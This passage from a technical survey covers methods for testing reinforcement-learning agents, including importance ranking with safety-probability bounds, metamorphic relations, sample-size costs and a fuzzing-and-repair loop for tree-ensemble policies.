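where U(s, a) is the best probability of staying safe that is still achievable after action a. In the first round, before any query, U(s, a) is the same as Q∗(s, a) with an outcome of 1 for staying safe and 0 for failing. The rank is then the largest loss, V∗ − Q∗, that any single decision in s could cause. The agent may have chosen well there, but the tester learns this only from the query.

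An invented example with three states shows how the steps work. A robot stands next to lava in state X:

| State | Actions | Rank at first | Rank if the policy goes forward at X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Forward into the lava, or turn and go to Y | 1 | 0 |
| Y | Wait in Y, or go to X | 0 | 1 |
| Z | Left to X, or right to Y | 0 | 1 |

At first, only the decision at X matters. Moving from Y to X doesn't lower the robot's highest probability of staying safe, because it could still turn at X. In all three states, that highest probability is 1 and the lowest is 0, so the tester knows nothing yet about this particular policy. The tester then queries the policy at X.

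If the policy turns, the tester deletes "forward" from the model. No remaining action leads into the lava, so the lowest probability rises to 1 in all three states, and the tester has proved the policy safe everywhere with one query. If the policy goes forward, X is unsafe, and the ranks of Y and Z rise to 1 because each now has an action that leads to certain failure. The tester queries those states next. The known unsafe region grows backwards from the lava until it includes every state from which the policy ends up in the lava.

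### Why a state can be safe without a query

The lowest probability assumes the worst possible action in every state where the tester has not queried the policy. The real policy is one of the policies this calculation covers, so its probability can't be lower. If the lowest probability is 0.97, for example, the policy meets a threshold of 0.95 whatever it does in the unqueried states. Each query rules out other actions in the queried state, so the lowest probability never falls and the highest never rises.

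Passing tests in state search never give this kind of assurance, because a failure may lie just outside the configurations tested. The highest and lowest probabilities here enclose the result of the policy under test, whereas the bounds used to confirm bugs enclose the best policy's result. The tester also learns the best policy's result here, because it is the highest probability in the first round, before any action has been deleted. When the highest and lowest probabilities meet, the difference between that first value and the final one is the agent's regret.

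Suppose that in state B of the Cart Pole example, the best achievable probability of staying safe is 0.20 after a push to either side. The rank of B is then 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, so the tester doesn't query the policy there. With a threshold of 0.95, B still counts as unsafe from the start. Without running the agent, the tester learns that B is dangerous and that neither push is safer than the other.

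Zero regret alone would not give B a rank of zero. Suppose pushing left kept the chance of safety at 0.20 and pushing right lowered it to 0.05. The rank would be 0.15, even if the agent always pushed left and so had no regret.

The method also works for the robot that turns left into a pit and would pull a door that needs pushing. If running out of time counts as a failure, both the junction and the door have a rank of 1 in the first round. The tester then finds both mistakes by querying the policy in those two states, even though the robot never reaches the door by itself.

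When only one starting state matters, a tester can build a smaller model that contains only the states the policy can reach from it. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the tool COOL-MC queries the policy in the starting state, adds the states to which the chosen action can lead, and repeats this for every state it reaches. The resulting model gives the exact failure probability from that start. Importance-driven testing needs the whole model, but it covers every possible start and usually skips many of the policy queries.

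### The gridworld and the drone

Pranger and colleagues first tested an agent on a 7 × 7 grid, where it had to reach a goal without touching lava. The agent can face four directions, so there are 196 states. The tiles around the lava are slippery, and a move forward on them succeeds only one time in three. The threshold was 1, so a state counts as safe only if the agent can never slip into the lava from there.

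After 33 queries in five rounds, the method had classified all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Choosing states at random, with the same calculations, required queries in almost every state. Some of the 51 unsafe states don't reflect mistakes by the agent, because no policy can rule out a slip there. This agent had always started from the same place in training. One round of testing showed that a second agent, trained from starting points all over the grid, was safe in every state where safety was possible.

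The method can also test performance, using the highest and lowest expected return instead of the safety probabilities. On a map of part of Barcelona with 426 states, an agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps while obeying one-way streets. The method queried the policy at the crossings, where the choice of road matters, and found wrong decisions at several. Random testing with 2,000 queries found only about 13 starting states from which the agent failed.

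The drone task has 25,517 states. A drone must reach its goal in the wind without hitting a building or leaving the area, with a probability of at least 0.95. The policies were not deep reinforcement-learning agents, but controllers that other researchers had designed to be safe. The table gives the number of states where a policy was unsafe although safe behaviour was possible, along with the total time for testing in ranked and in random order:

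| Wind noise | Avoidably unsafe states | Time, ranked order | Time, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 269 s | 1,793 s |
| 0.25 | 0 | 320 s | 2,227 s |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,264 s | 2,570 s |
| 0.75 | 15 | 1,383 s | 2,844 s |
| 1.0 | 775 | 2,422 s | 4,016 s |

Ranking made the test almost seven times as fast with little wind, but less than twice as fast with the most wind. The queries took only a fraction of a second. Ranking saves time because it settles the states in fewer rounds, and each round recalculates the probabilities for the whole model.

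Random testing found 613 failed runs at a noise level of 0.75. It used 50,000 queries and at most three steps per test, so it would have started from the 15 avoidably unsafe states only about ten times. Nearly all of its failures must therefore have come from states where no policy could meet the threshold, or from chance in states that met it.

### Clustering a large state space

Pranger and colleagues modelled the Atari game Skiing, in which a skier must avoid trees and poles, with about 2.2 million states. Testing even the highly ranked states would take a lot of computation, so the researchers grouped those with a rank above 0.8 into clusters of similar states. They ran the agent from a random 20 per cent of the states in each cluster. They marked a cluster as unsafe if any of its runs ended in a collision, and as safe otherwise.

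Grouping states into clusters averaging 25 states each cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five. Total running time fell by only about a third, from 127 to 86 minutes, because calculating the probabilities still took 40 minutes. Larger clusters made the method slower, because one failure marked more states as unsafe and the method then needed more tests around the enlarged unsafe region. The agent avoided every collision unless it started too close to an obstacle.

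Clustering removes the guarantee. In a cluster of 25 states, the tester runs the agent from only five. If the agent fails from one of the 25, the tester has an 80 per cent chance of missing the failure. If it fails from five, the chance of missing all five is still 29 per cent. A missed failure also affects other states, because later calculations treat the whole cluster as safe. Marking safe states as unsafe is less harmful, but it makes the agent look worse than it is.

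### When there is no exact model

Even without clustering, the proof applies only to the model. If the wind is stronger than the model assumes, a state with a calculated safety of 0.96 may have a true safety below 0.95. With a threshold of 1, the exact probabilities don't matter, but the proof can fail if the model leaves out a single possible slip.

Most deep reinforcement-learning tasks do not come with a finite model. Dividing each of Cart Pole's four values into 100 intervals would produce 100 million states, about 45 times as many as in Skiing. Each state would also cover a range of values, and the network might push left in one part of that range and right in another, so a single query would not settle what the policy does there.

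*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) presents CASTLE, a method that learns a finite model from recorded episodes. CASTLE groups similar observations and merges groups when statistical tests find no difference in what happens afterwards. It then calculates a policy from the model, runs that policy to collect new episodes, and updates the model with them. For Cart Pole, Mountain Car, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, the learned models were accurate enough to produce policies that solved the tasks. They may not be accurate enough for a safety proof, because the lowest safety probability depends on dangerous states. A good policy avoids many of these states, so the model may be inaccurate there.

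Later work puts limits on the model's errors. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. The ranges are wide enough that all the true probabilities lie inside them with a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent. A calculation that assumes the worst values in every range gives a lower bound on safety that holds with the same confidence. The paper uses this bound for shielding, which blocks dangerous actions while the agent runs. In principle, importance-driven testing could calculate its lowest probabilities from such a model to give a guarantee with a known chance of error.

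Such a guarantee needs a lot of data. Suppose a model has 1,000 transitions and the tester wants to be 95 per cent confident that the probability ranges for all of them are correct. The tester can allow each range an error probability of 0.005 per cent. If the robot then makes 1,000 moves on a tile without slipping, the tester can conclude only that the chance of a slip is below about 1 per cent. Data alone can therefore never establish a safety probability of exactly 1. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore assumes that the tester knows either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. If every possible slip has a probability of at least 10 per cent, 1,000 moves without one are more than enough to rule it out.

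*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the tester has a fixed policy and a simulator but no model, and wants evidence that the policy is certain to reach its goal. The paper calls a method efficient if the number of samples grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions and the size of the policy. Even an efficient method can require many samples when the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish formal guarantees from probabilistic ones, and replacing a given model with a learned one changes a method's guarantee from formal to probabilistic.

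The restriction to deterministic policies looks easier to remove. Pranger and colleagues delete every action except the one the policy picks, which makes no sense if the policy picks at random, and they leave that case to future work. But many networks output a probability for each action, and the tester can use these probabilities to average the effects of the actions. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) checks policies that act at random this way. The tester then needs access to the probabilities, not just the chosen action.

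### Estimating importance from behaviour

A tester can look for states where the choice of policy matters even without a model. Betten and colleagues run several separately trained policies from each candidate state. The state's difficulty is the share of policies that fail, or zero if all of them fail. With five policies, the highest possible score is 0.8, for a state that only one policy survives. The method groups states by the behaviour they cause and keeps the most difficult state in each group, so testers can reuse these states on later agents. Like the rank, the score ignores states where every choice leads to failure. But it reflects all the decisions in the rest of the episode, and a solvable state also scores zero if none of the five policies solves it.

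Other researchers treat an agent's uncertainty about which action to take as a sign that a state is important. *DiVeR* (2026) samples several candidate actions for a robot in the same state and measures how much they differ. The actions are usually similar while an arm moves through empty space and more varied just before it grasps an object. This spread correlated with a measure of importance based on actual runs. *CARL* (2025) similarly uses entropy, which is high when an agent spreads its choices over several actions, to decide which states to train on more.

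Neither method was designed for testing, and both can overlook serious mistakes. An agent that has never learned to recognise lava may walk straight into it. Its candidate actions would be nearly identical and the entropy close to zero, even though that state would have a rank of 1 in a correct model.

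## Comparing an agent's behaviour across related situations

To judge a decision by its outcome, a tester needs something to compare it with, such as a planner's solution, a rival policy, a forced action or a model of the task. Metamorphic testing instead uses the agent's own behaviour in a related situation. The technique comes from ordinary software testing, where it helps when nobody knows the correct output. A tester who doesn't know the factorial of 20 can still check that a program's answer for 21 is 21 times its answer for 20. If it isn't, at least one of the answers is wrong. But a program that always returns twice the correct value would pass, because both answers are wrong by the same factor.

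### Failing an easier version of the task

Eniser and colleagues compare each situation with an easier version, which they call a relaxation. In their Highway game, an agent drives along a two-lane road and must avoid other cars, so removing a car ahead makes the task easier. If the agent gets through with six cars on the road but crashes when one of them is removed, the crash was avoidable, because the same driving would have worked with five.

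Formally, state t relaxes state s if every policy has a counterpart that succeeds from t whenever the original policy succeeds from s, given the same random events. Let P be the agent's failure probability and P∗ the lowest that any policy could reach. Then

P∗(t) ≤ P∗(s) ≤ P(s)

If the agent fails more often from t than from s, its regret at t is at least P(t) − P(s). Suppose it crashes in 10 per cent of episodes with six cars and in 30 per cent with five. Its regret with five cars is then at least 0.20. The tester can establish this without a second policy for comparison.

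The argument fails if the change has side effects. In Highway, the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes, so removing one doesn't affect the rest. On a real road, another driver might speed up to fill the gap, so five cars could be harder to avoid than six.

In a deterministic task, the definition is much easier to satisfy. If s has a solution, t relaxes s whenever t has one too, even if the two solutions look nothing alike. The relation then only has to guarantee that the situation in which the agent failed was solvable.

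Eniser and colleagues find test states by taking short random walks through the game and keeping the states that differ enough from those already kept. If the agent fails from one of these states, they run it from up to 500 harder versions of that state, each with a single small change, under the same random events. If the agent succeeds from any of these versions, the original failure was avoidable. The changes must be small because an agent that has failed a task is unlikely to succeed at a much harder one.

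They tested well-trained agents in three games. In Highway, they made a state harder by adding a car at a safe distance. In Lunar Lander, they raised the ground, which leaves the craft less time to land. In Bipedal Walker, they made the ground rougher. On average, they confirmed 71.2 avoidable failures in Highway, 59.1 in Lunar Lander and 13.3 in Bipedal Walker. The Lunar Lander figure was only 22.5 when all the walks used purely random actions, because these often lead to states where a crash is unavoidable. Letting the agent's action probabilities guide some of the walks reduced this problem.

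Highway is simple enough to compute exactly which failures were avoidable. There were 79.8, and the relation identified 89 per cent of them. In Lunar Lander, a separate search showed that at least half of the agent's failures were unavoidable.

Fixing the random events makes each comparison quick, but it can make a good decision look like a mistake. Suppose braking prevents a crash in 99 per cent of cases, and accelerating prevents one only in the remaining 1 per cent. If the tester happens to fix random events from that 1 per cent, an agent that brakes appears to have chosen wrongly. This seems uncommon in practice. When Eniser and colleagues compared failure rates over 50 runs instead, they confirmed 98 per cent of the failures reported in Lunar Lander.

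The 50-run comparison alone flagged 553 states in Highway, compared with 589 for an exact calculation. It finds many more states than the quick check because it can detect states from which the agent fails only occasionally. However, it accepts a difference of any size between the two estimated rates, and with up to 500 comparisons per state, some differences will be due to chance.

The Cart Pole check in *Gimitest* applies the same method, with a smaller pole angle as the easier start. It found more than 100 bugs, typically with higher or negative starting angles and positions. A smaller angle doesn't always make the start easier, but standard Cart Pole has no random events after the start, so each failure is a real bug as long as some policy could have kept the pole up from that start. The doubtful cases are starts where the pole is already swinging too fast to save. Without the total number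 of tests, we can't tell from the bug count how often the policy fails.

### Deriving the relation from the task

In these games, people decided what makes a situation easier. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, let a program work it out from a formal description of a planning task. The program splits the task's variables into groups, analyses each group separately and adds up the results. This gives a dominance function, D(s, t), which is a guaranteed minimum for how many moves shorter the best solution from t is than the best solution from s. It follows that

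shortest solution from t ≤ agent's solution from s − D(s, t)

Suppose the agent takes 20 moves from s, and D(s, t) is 3. A solution of at most 17 moves exists from t, so t is a bug if the agent takes 18, even though it did better from t than from s. D can also be negative. If it is −2, t may be harder than s, but by at most two moves. A solution of at most 22 moves then exists from t, so t is a bug if the agent takes 25.

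With the dominance function, the tester can thus use an existing run to get the upper limit that Steinmetz and colleagues showed is needed to confirm a bug.

Eisenhut and colleagues use the function in two ways. State morphing changes one variable of the test state at a time and runs the agent from up to ten of the resulting states. Bound maintenance stores the shortest solution length known for every state tested so far and uses D to pass each improvement on to the other states. It can also take in solutions found by search. The table shows the share of test states that each method confirmed as bugs in four of the nine planning domains:

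| Domain | State morphing | Bound maintenance | Search alone | Bound maintenance with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0% | 32.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Satellite | 42.7% | 52.7% | 54.5% | 58.1% |
| Storage | 10.8% | 3.8% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Transport | 25.0% | 27.5% | 35.3% | 35.4% |

The relations alone missed many bugs that search found. Adding them to search made little or no difference in three of these four domains, but in VisitAll, one of the other five, it raised the share from 69.5 to 82.0 per cent. The relations' main advantage is speed. With a small amount of search built in, bound maintenance was generally faster than the search-based methods, and in Transport, search took more than half an hour to catch up. These were deterministic planning tasks, and a simulator such as CARLA has no formal description from which a program could derive D.

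### Mirrored states and mirrored actions

A relation can also concern a single action. Under a simple rule that Eniser and colleagues tried, an agent that succeeds from the harder state should take the same first action from the easier one. In Highway, this rule caught 40.3 avoidable failures, little more than half as many as comparing whole episodes did. The rule can miss a failure when the fatal mistake comes after the first action. It also raises false alarms, because the agent may have switched to another action that works just as well.

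Cart Pole's mirror symmetry shows how such a relation can mislead in both directions. Take a state s with the cart half a unit to the right of the centre and moving right, and the pole leaning three degrees to the right and swinging right. In the mirrored state, the cart is half a unit to the left, and everything leans and moves to the left. Gusts are equally likely from either side. If a push to the right in s succeeds with probability 0.95 and a push to the left with 0.60, these figures swap in the mirrored state. The relation expects the agent to push in opposite directions in the two states, and four cases are possible:

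| Success in s after left / right push | Agent's push in s | Agent's push in mirrored state | Relation | Faulty decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.95 | Right | Left | Holds | 0 |
| 0.60 / 0.95 | Right | Right | Violated | 1 |
| 0.95 / 0.95 | Right | Right | Violated | 0 |
| 0.60 / 0.95 | Left | Right | Holds | 2 |

In the third case, the violation is harmless because both pushes are equally good. Some such violations are inevitable. When the cart is still at the centre with the pole upright and motionless, the state is its own mirror image, so an agent that always takes the same action in a given state must violate the relation there.

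In the last case, the agent is wrong in both states but consistent, so checking the relation does not expose the mistakes. A tester can distinguish the second case from the third by forcing the opposite push in each state and comparing the outcomes, but only a violation gives the tester a reason to examine a particular pair of states.

Comparing whole episodes removes the harmless violations. Mirrored states are equally difficult, so each counts as a relaxation of the other. If there are no gusts and the agent keeps the pole up from one state but drops it from the mirrored one, the drop was avoidable. This test would work well on the Cart Pole agent that Lin and colleagues mapped, which failed on the left side of the range but not on the right. It would still miss an agent that drops the pole from both states.

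### Relations for any agent

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MDPMORPH*, propose nine relations that don't depend on the task:

- **Similar first action (three relations):** a slight change to the starting state should leave the agent's first action the same, or nearly the same if actions are continuous. The change can be random noise, a constant shift or a change of scale.
- **Similar ending (three relations):** after the same three kinds of change, the last few states of the episode should be close to the original ones.
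- **More reward over time:** from the same start, a longer run should collect more reward than a shorter one.
- **Repeatable states:** two runs from the same start should pass through similar states.
- **Repeatable rewards:** two runs from the same start should collect similar rewards along the way.

The relations assume that the agent is deterministic and has no memory, that small changes in state and action have limited effects on the next state and reward, and that all randomness comes from the environment.

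Most of these relations need a threshold for what counts as "similar", which a program learns from the original agent. Whenever that agent violates a relation, the program loosens the threshold, until the agent no longer violates the relation in any test. The original agent is therefore guaranteed to pass these tests, and any faults in its behaviour are treated as correct. Li, Zheng and colleagues state that thresholds learned this way are suitable only for regression testing, which checks whether a later version of an agent has become worse.

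They evaluated the relations on mutants, copies of an agent with deliberate damage such as shuffled weights or a disabled layer. There were 80 mutants for each of three tasks:

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants detected by an average relation | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Episodes completed by original agent | 95% | 96% | 90% |
| Episodes completed by median mutant | 0% | 53% | 0% |
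| Mutants that completed fewer episodes than the original | 76 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 75 of 80 |

Every mutant violated at least one relation, and the average detection rate was 84 per cent. The best relation, repeatable rewards, detected 96 or 97 per cent of the mutants in each task. But most of these mutants could hardly do the task. Counting completed episodes would have detected 95 per cent of them in Cart Pole, all of them in Lunar Lander and 94 per cent in Bipedal Walker. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the relations can find subtle faults that ordinary tests miss.

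The relation about similar first actions also can't hold everywhere in Cart Pole. Any two states can be connected by a chain of small changes, so if no small change altered the push, the agent would push the same way in every state. A good agent must switch from left to right somewhere, and two nearby states on either side of that point will violate the relation. These violations are usually harmless, because both pushes tend to be about equally good near the switch. The original agent had no violations in the tests, but the tests covered only a small range of starting states.

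### Changes that should not shorten the route

*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* uses relations to look for inefficiency rather than failure. Its agents search simulated homes for objects. They learned by imitating shortest paths, not by reinforcement learning, but the test needs only their behaviour. Each relation makes a change that should not help an optimal agent, and a violation occurs if the agent then reaches its target in fewer steps. The researchers tried 200 tasks per relation with each of four agents:

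| Change | Tasks with a shorter route afterwards |
|---|---|
| Head for a different object for the first quarter of the route | 33.6% |
| Replace the action halfway through with an unrelated one | 20.3% |
| Narrow the camera's field of view by up to a quarter | 36.9% |
| Change materials or lighting | 37.0% |

The average was 31.9 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for the best of six other testing methods. In one home, an agent took 149 steps to find a bed in bright light but 44 in dimmer light, apparently because the bed then stood out better from its surroundings.

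If the layout of the home stays the same, a shorter second route proves that the first was longer than necessary, but not that the agent chose badly, because the agent didn't know where the object was. If the agent stands between two unexplored rooms that are equally likely to contain the object, searching the left room first is as good a decision as searching the right one. If a change in lighting only makes the agent start with the other room, its route becomes shorter in half of all homes, and the tester records a violation each time.

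Luck could therefore explain many of the violations, and the percentages don't show how many. Comparing average route lengths over many homes would help. An optimal agent could ignore the edges of a wider picture, so if agents with a narrower view found objects sooner on average, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

### Enforcing the relation to see if it helps

The method of Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, counts a violation as a weakness only if correcting it raises the return. It has three steps:

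1. A program watches the agent play and extracts rules that describe its choices. In the game Pac-Man, one such rule is "don't go north if there is a wall to the north and no food there".
2. A relation written by the tester extends each rule to similar situations. Rotating the Pac-Man rule by 90 degrees at a time gives the same rule for east, south and west.
3. The tester runs the agent with the extended rules in force, overriding its choices where they conflict, and compares the average return with that of the agent on its own.

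If the return is significantly higher with the rules, the agent had learned something useful in one situation but didn't apply it in others. For example, the rule about walls raised the return in two Pac-Man levels. The test doesn't flag harmless violations, because replacing an action with an equally good one doesn't raise the return. It also misses a bad habit that the agent has in every direction, because the extended rules only repeat it.

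In six Pac-Man levels, between 8 and 16 per cent of the extended rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4 per cent of randomly generated ones. In five driving tasks, 5 to 16 per cent of the extended rule sets did so, but randomly generated ones did better in three of the tasks. The symmetries the researchers wrote for driving, such as treating a change to the left lane like a change to the right, may not match the task well. The lowest figure, 5 per cent, could also be due to chance, because the significance test allows up to 5 per cent of useless rule sets to pass.

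The researchers then combined the helpful rule sets. In the full-size Pac-Man level with capsules, which make the ghosts temporarily vulnerable, this raised the mean return from 1,591 to 2,014. Training the agent for twice as long gave a mean return of 1,552. In one driving task, set at a junction, the rules raised the mean return only from 11.5 to 12.7.

### Who writes the relations

People wrote all of these relations except Eisenhut and colleagues' dominance functions, and each one depends on some knowledge of the task. That knowledge can be modest, such as the fact that a road with fewer cars is easier. Eniser and colleagues suggest that a program could produce some relaxations without knowledge of the task, for instance by postponing a deadline or increasing a supply of fuel. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes another aid, relation patterns,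 templates that each cover many relations. In one pattern, the output of the changed test should be a subset of the original output.

Language models can also draft relations. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) reviews several attempts, including one in which ChatGPT proposed relations for nine software systems. Domain experts had to verify those relations, and the researchers concluded that people should stay involved. The same caution applies when testing agents, because a plausible but false relation, such as "a smaller pole angle is always easier", can cause a test to report good behaviour as a fault.

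Violations of a correct relation can matter little in practice. An earlier study found that the chess engine Stockfish gave inconsistent analyses of essentially identical positions. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) reproduces these results under the same conditions, but points out that the engine searched only 10 half-moves ahead and that some positions were randomly generated. Such inconsistencies may not affect how the engine plays a real game.

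How often a relation raises false alarms depends mainly on what it compares. With a valid relaxation in a deterministic task, every violation is a real bug. In Lunar Lander, where chance is involved, the false-alarm rate was about 2 per cent, judged by repeated runs. These experiments give no false-alarm rate for relations about single actions or search routes, because Eniser and colleagues counted only the correct detections of their same-action rule, and the study of household agents counted every shorter route as a fault. A tester using such relations has to check a sample of the violations, for example by forcing the alternative action and running the rest of the episode several times.

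## Costs, blind spots and combined use

Decision probing takes a lot of computation, mainly because the tester has to run the rest of an episode many times to check one action. State search doesn't need these repeated runs, because a single failed episode is already a result, though a less informative one. State search also only has to set up the start of an episode, while a tester who forces an action must restore the simulator to a state in the middle of one. This can rule out decision probing on a physical robot, because an engineer can return the robot to its starting position but not to the middle of a fall.

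| Method | What the tester needs | What the test returns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State search | Control of the start, an oracle, the legal range of each setting | Configurations in which the agent fails | Whether the failure was avoidable, and which decision caused it |
| Rival policy or planner | The same start for both, and something that can solve the task | A lower limit on the agent's regret | Failures that the rival shares or the planner cannot solve |
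| Forced actions | Restoring states in mid-episode | The effect of one decision | Mistakes that only several changes together would correct |
| Fault analysis, importance ranking | A formal model of the task | Faulty decisions, sometimes a proof of safety | Whatever the model leaves out |
| Metamorphic relations | A correct rule about the task | Pairs of situations in which the agent is inconsistent | Mistakes that the agent makes consistently |

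State search needs some knowledge of the task too. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the fuzzer by Pang and colleagues alters environments with user-defined operations. If those operations never change road friction, for example, the search can't find an agent's weakness on ice.

### The cost of a failure and of a faulty decision

In the Cart Pole example with random gusts, the agent fails in 10 per cent of episodes from state A, 80 per cent from B and 30 per cent from C. With a failure probability of p, the first failure takes 1/p runs on average, which is 10 runs from A, 1.25 from B and 3.3 from C. Finding a failure therefore takes the fewest runs from B, where the agent's regret is zero.

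Judging a decision takes more runs. Suppose that a different first push at A would lower the failure probability from 0.10 to 0.01, the lowest that any policy could reach. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, at the 5 per cent two-sided significance level, the tester needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs with each action. For A, this is 7.85 × 0.0999 / 0.0081, or about 97.

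The number of runs grows quickly when the tester doesn't know which decision to suspect. An episode of 200 steps with four available actions has three alternatives at each step, or 600 in total. Testing each alternative 97 times takes 58,200 runs, and testing the agent's own action 97 times at each step brings the total to 77,600. If no alternative made any difference, about 30 of the 600 comparisons would still look significant by chance. Dividing the 5 per cent significance threshold by 600 corrects for this, but raises the requirement to about 280 runs per action, or 225,000 in total.

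In the CARLA experiments by Kang and colleagues, where episodes also last up to 200 steps, one test took about 18 seconds. At that speed, the 77,600 full episodes needed to examine a single recorded episode would take 16 days. A simulator that can restore a saved state directly would cut this to about eight days, because each run would cover only the rest of the episode, on average half of it.

### Reducing the number of runs

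A tester can first check whether a state is worth examining. At C, the agent fails in 30 per cent of episodes and the rival policy in 12 per cent, a difference that takes about 77 runs per policy to detect. These 154 runs show that the agent does something wrong after C. At B, the same check would show no advantage for the rival, so the tester could put off the 77,600 runs, which would find nothing there.

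Ranking reduces the number of decisions to test. Testing all four actions at only the 20 top-ranked steps would take 7,760 runs instead of 77,600. However, the statistical rankings need thousands of runs of their own and can still place a faulty decision low on the list.

In a deterministic task, a search for the fault can also skip most steps. Once no policy can avoid failure, none can at any later step in the episode, so the tester can repeatedly halve the stretch that contains the fault. For 200 steps, this takes about eight checks of whether a safe policy still exists. Each check is itself a search, but it can be fast with an available model and a suitable algorithm. Jain and colleagues settled almost all of their test states in a fraction of a second, but value iteration, a standard method that calculates values for the whole model, nearly always exceeded their memory limit of 12 gigabytes.

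A deterministic simulator saves the most simulation time, because each alternative needs only one run and the recorded episode already shows the result of the agent's own actions. The 600 alternatives then take 600 partial runs, which is about as much simulation as 300 full episodes, or an hour and a half at CARLA's speed. Testing every pair of changes would still take 179,100 runs. If the simulator is deterministic only because the tester fixed its random draws, the results apply only to those draws.

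### What happens when the agent changes

Developers usually retrain an agent after testing it, so it matters how long a finding stays useful. A failing configuration remains a valid test, and the tester can rerun it on the new agent in one episode, though the result may well be different. When Xu and colleagues took failures found during training and reran them on finished agents, more than half of those in the Parking task had disappeared. Chance makes such reruns harder to interpret. A single pass from A is almost no evidence about the new agent, since the old one also passed nine times out of ten.

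Retraining can remove a faulty decision in several ways. The new agent may never reach the state, may choose another action there, or may act differently afterwards so that the original choice is no longer worse than the alternative. Retraining can also make a harmless decision faulty. In the earlier example, turning left into the pit was no worse than turning right, because the right turn led to a door that the robot couldn't open. If retraining teaches the robot to open the door, turning left becomes a mistake, although nothing at the junction has changed.

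This problem affects measurements that let the agent finish the episode. Jain and colleagues define a fault in a way that depends only on the task, so it remains a mistake for every later agent. The tester can give the recorded state to the new network and check whether it picks the same action, without running an episode.

Old findings can't reveal new weaknesses, however. In Kang and colleagues' repair experiment, one repair fixed 12 known failures and introduced 15 others.

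### Test suites for many agents

Betten and colleagues measured how well tests carry over from one agent to another. They trained more than 100 policies for each of four simplified Atari games and divided the best into two groups of similar strength. They used one group of 15 to select the tests, then ran those tests on 20 other policies. A policy failed a test if the game ended within ten steps.

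MDPFuzz found at least 20,000 failures of the best policy in each game. Two sets of tests were built from these failures, one based on that policy's failures alone and the other using a difficulty score, which is the share of the 15 policies that fail a solvable test.

| Game | Failure rate of the 20 policies, tests based on one policy | Increase with tests chosen by 15 policies | Share of one-policy tests confirmed as solvable |
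|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42% | 5 points | 74% |
| Breakout | 24% | 17 points | 63% |
| Seaquest | 50% | 11 points | 89% |
| Space Invaders | 88% | 6 points | 38% |

In Breakout, when one policy failed a test, another equally well-trained policy failed it less than a quarter of the time, so most failures were specific to the agent that the fuzzer had tested. The high rate of shared failures in Space Invaders may partly come from impossible tests, because 62 per cent of the tests in that game have no policy known to pass them.

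The score works better for guiding the search than for filtering its results. When Betten and colleagues used it to guide a genetic algorithm in Seaquest, the 20 policies failed 92 per cent of the selected tests, compared with 61 per cent of those filtered from MDPFuzz's failures.

Each policy added to the selecting group requires one more simulation run per candidate test and brings a smaller benefit than the last. With m policies, the highest possible score is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.93 for 15 policies and 0.95 for 20. Going from 15 to 20 increases the number of runs by a third but raises the highest possible score by less than 0.02. Training the policies takes additional computation, unless the developer already has them from earlier experiments.

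Choosing only the highest-scoring tests can produce a set that mostly separates one policy from the rest. In Asterix, the 20 policies failed the 2,500 highest-scoring tests 95 per cent of the time, but one policy accounted for 91 per cent of all the passes. Keeping the most difficult test for each kind of behaviour instead spread the passes almost evenly over the 20 policies.

All the policies came from the same training algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tests would be equally hard for agents trained differently. The ten-step limit also restricts the tests to immediate dangers, so a mistake that leads to a loss 50 steps later would not count.

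### A loop of fuzzing, analysis and repair

He and colleagues' Delta joins the two approaches by training a rival on the records of a safety search. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues go further and repeat four steps until they find no more faults or run out of time:

1. **Fuzzing.** A search looks for runs that end in failure. Where an action can have several random outcomes, the fuzzer favours the ones that seem closest to a failure. It therefore searches for bad luck as well as for bad starts.
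2. **Fault analysis.** The method by Jain and colleagues traces each failed run back to the faulty decision.
3. **Fault fixing.** A repair changes the policy so that it no longer takes the faulty action in any of the recorded states.
4. **Verification.** When fuzzing and analysis find no new faults, a program tries to prove that no unsafe run exists. If it finds one instead, that run goes back to step 2.

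Cascioli and colleagues did not repair neural networks directly, but sets of 20 decision trees trained to imitate neural policies, because trees are easier to repair precisely. Each tree sorts a state into one of its leaves, and each leaf holds a number for every action. The policy adds up the numbers from all 20 trees and takes the action with the highest total. For example, if accelerating totals 1.0 and braking 0.9 in a state where accelerating is a fault, raising the number for braking by slightly more than 0.1 in one of the leaves that state reaches fixes the fault.

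For many faults at once, an optimisation program looks for the smallest total change to the leaves under which, in every recorded state,

total for the faulty action < highest total among the other actions

Sometimes no such change exists, for example when two states fall into the same leaves but need different actions. The program then adds a tree that separates them. The repair only has to replace the faulty action with a different one, which may also be faulty. The next round of the loop can detect this, and it won't switch back to the earlier action because the loop keeps all earlier faults on its list.

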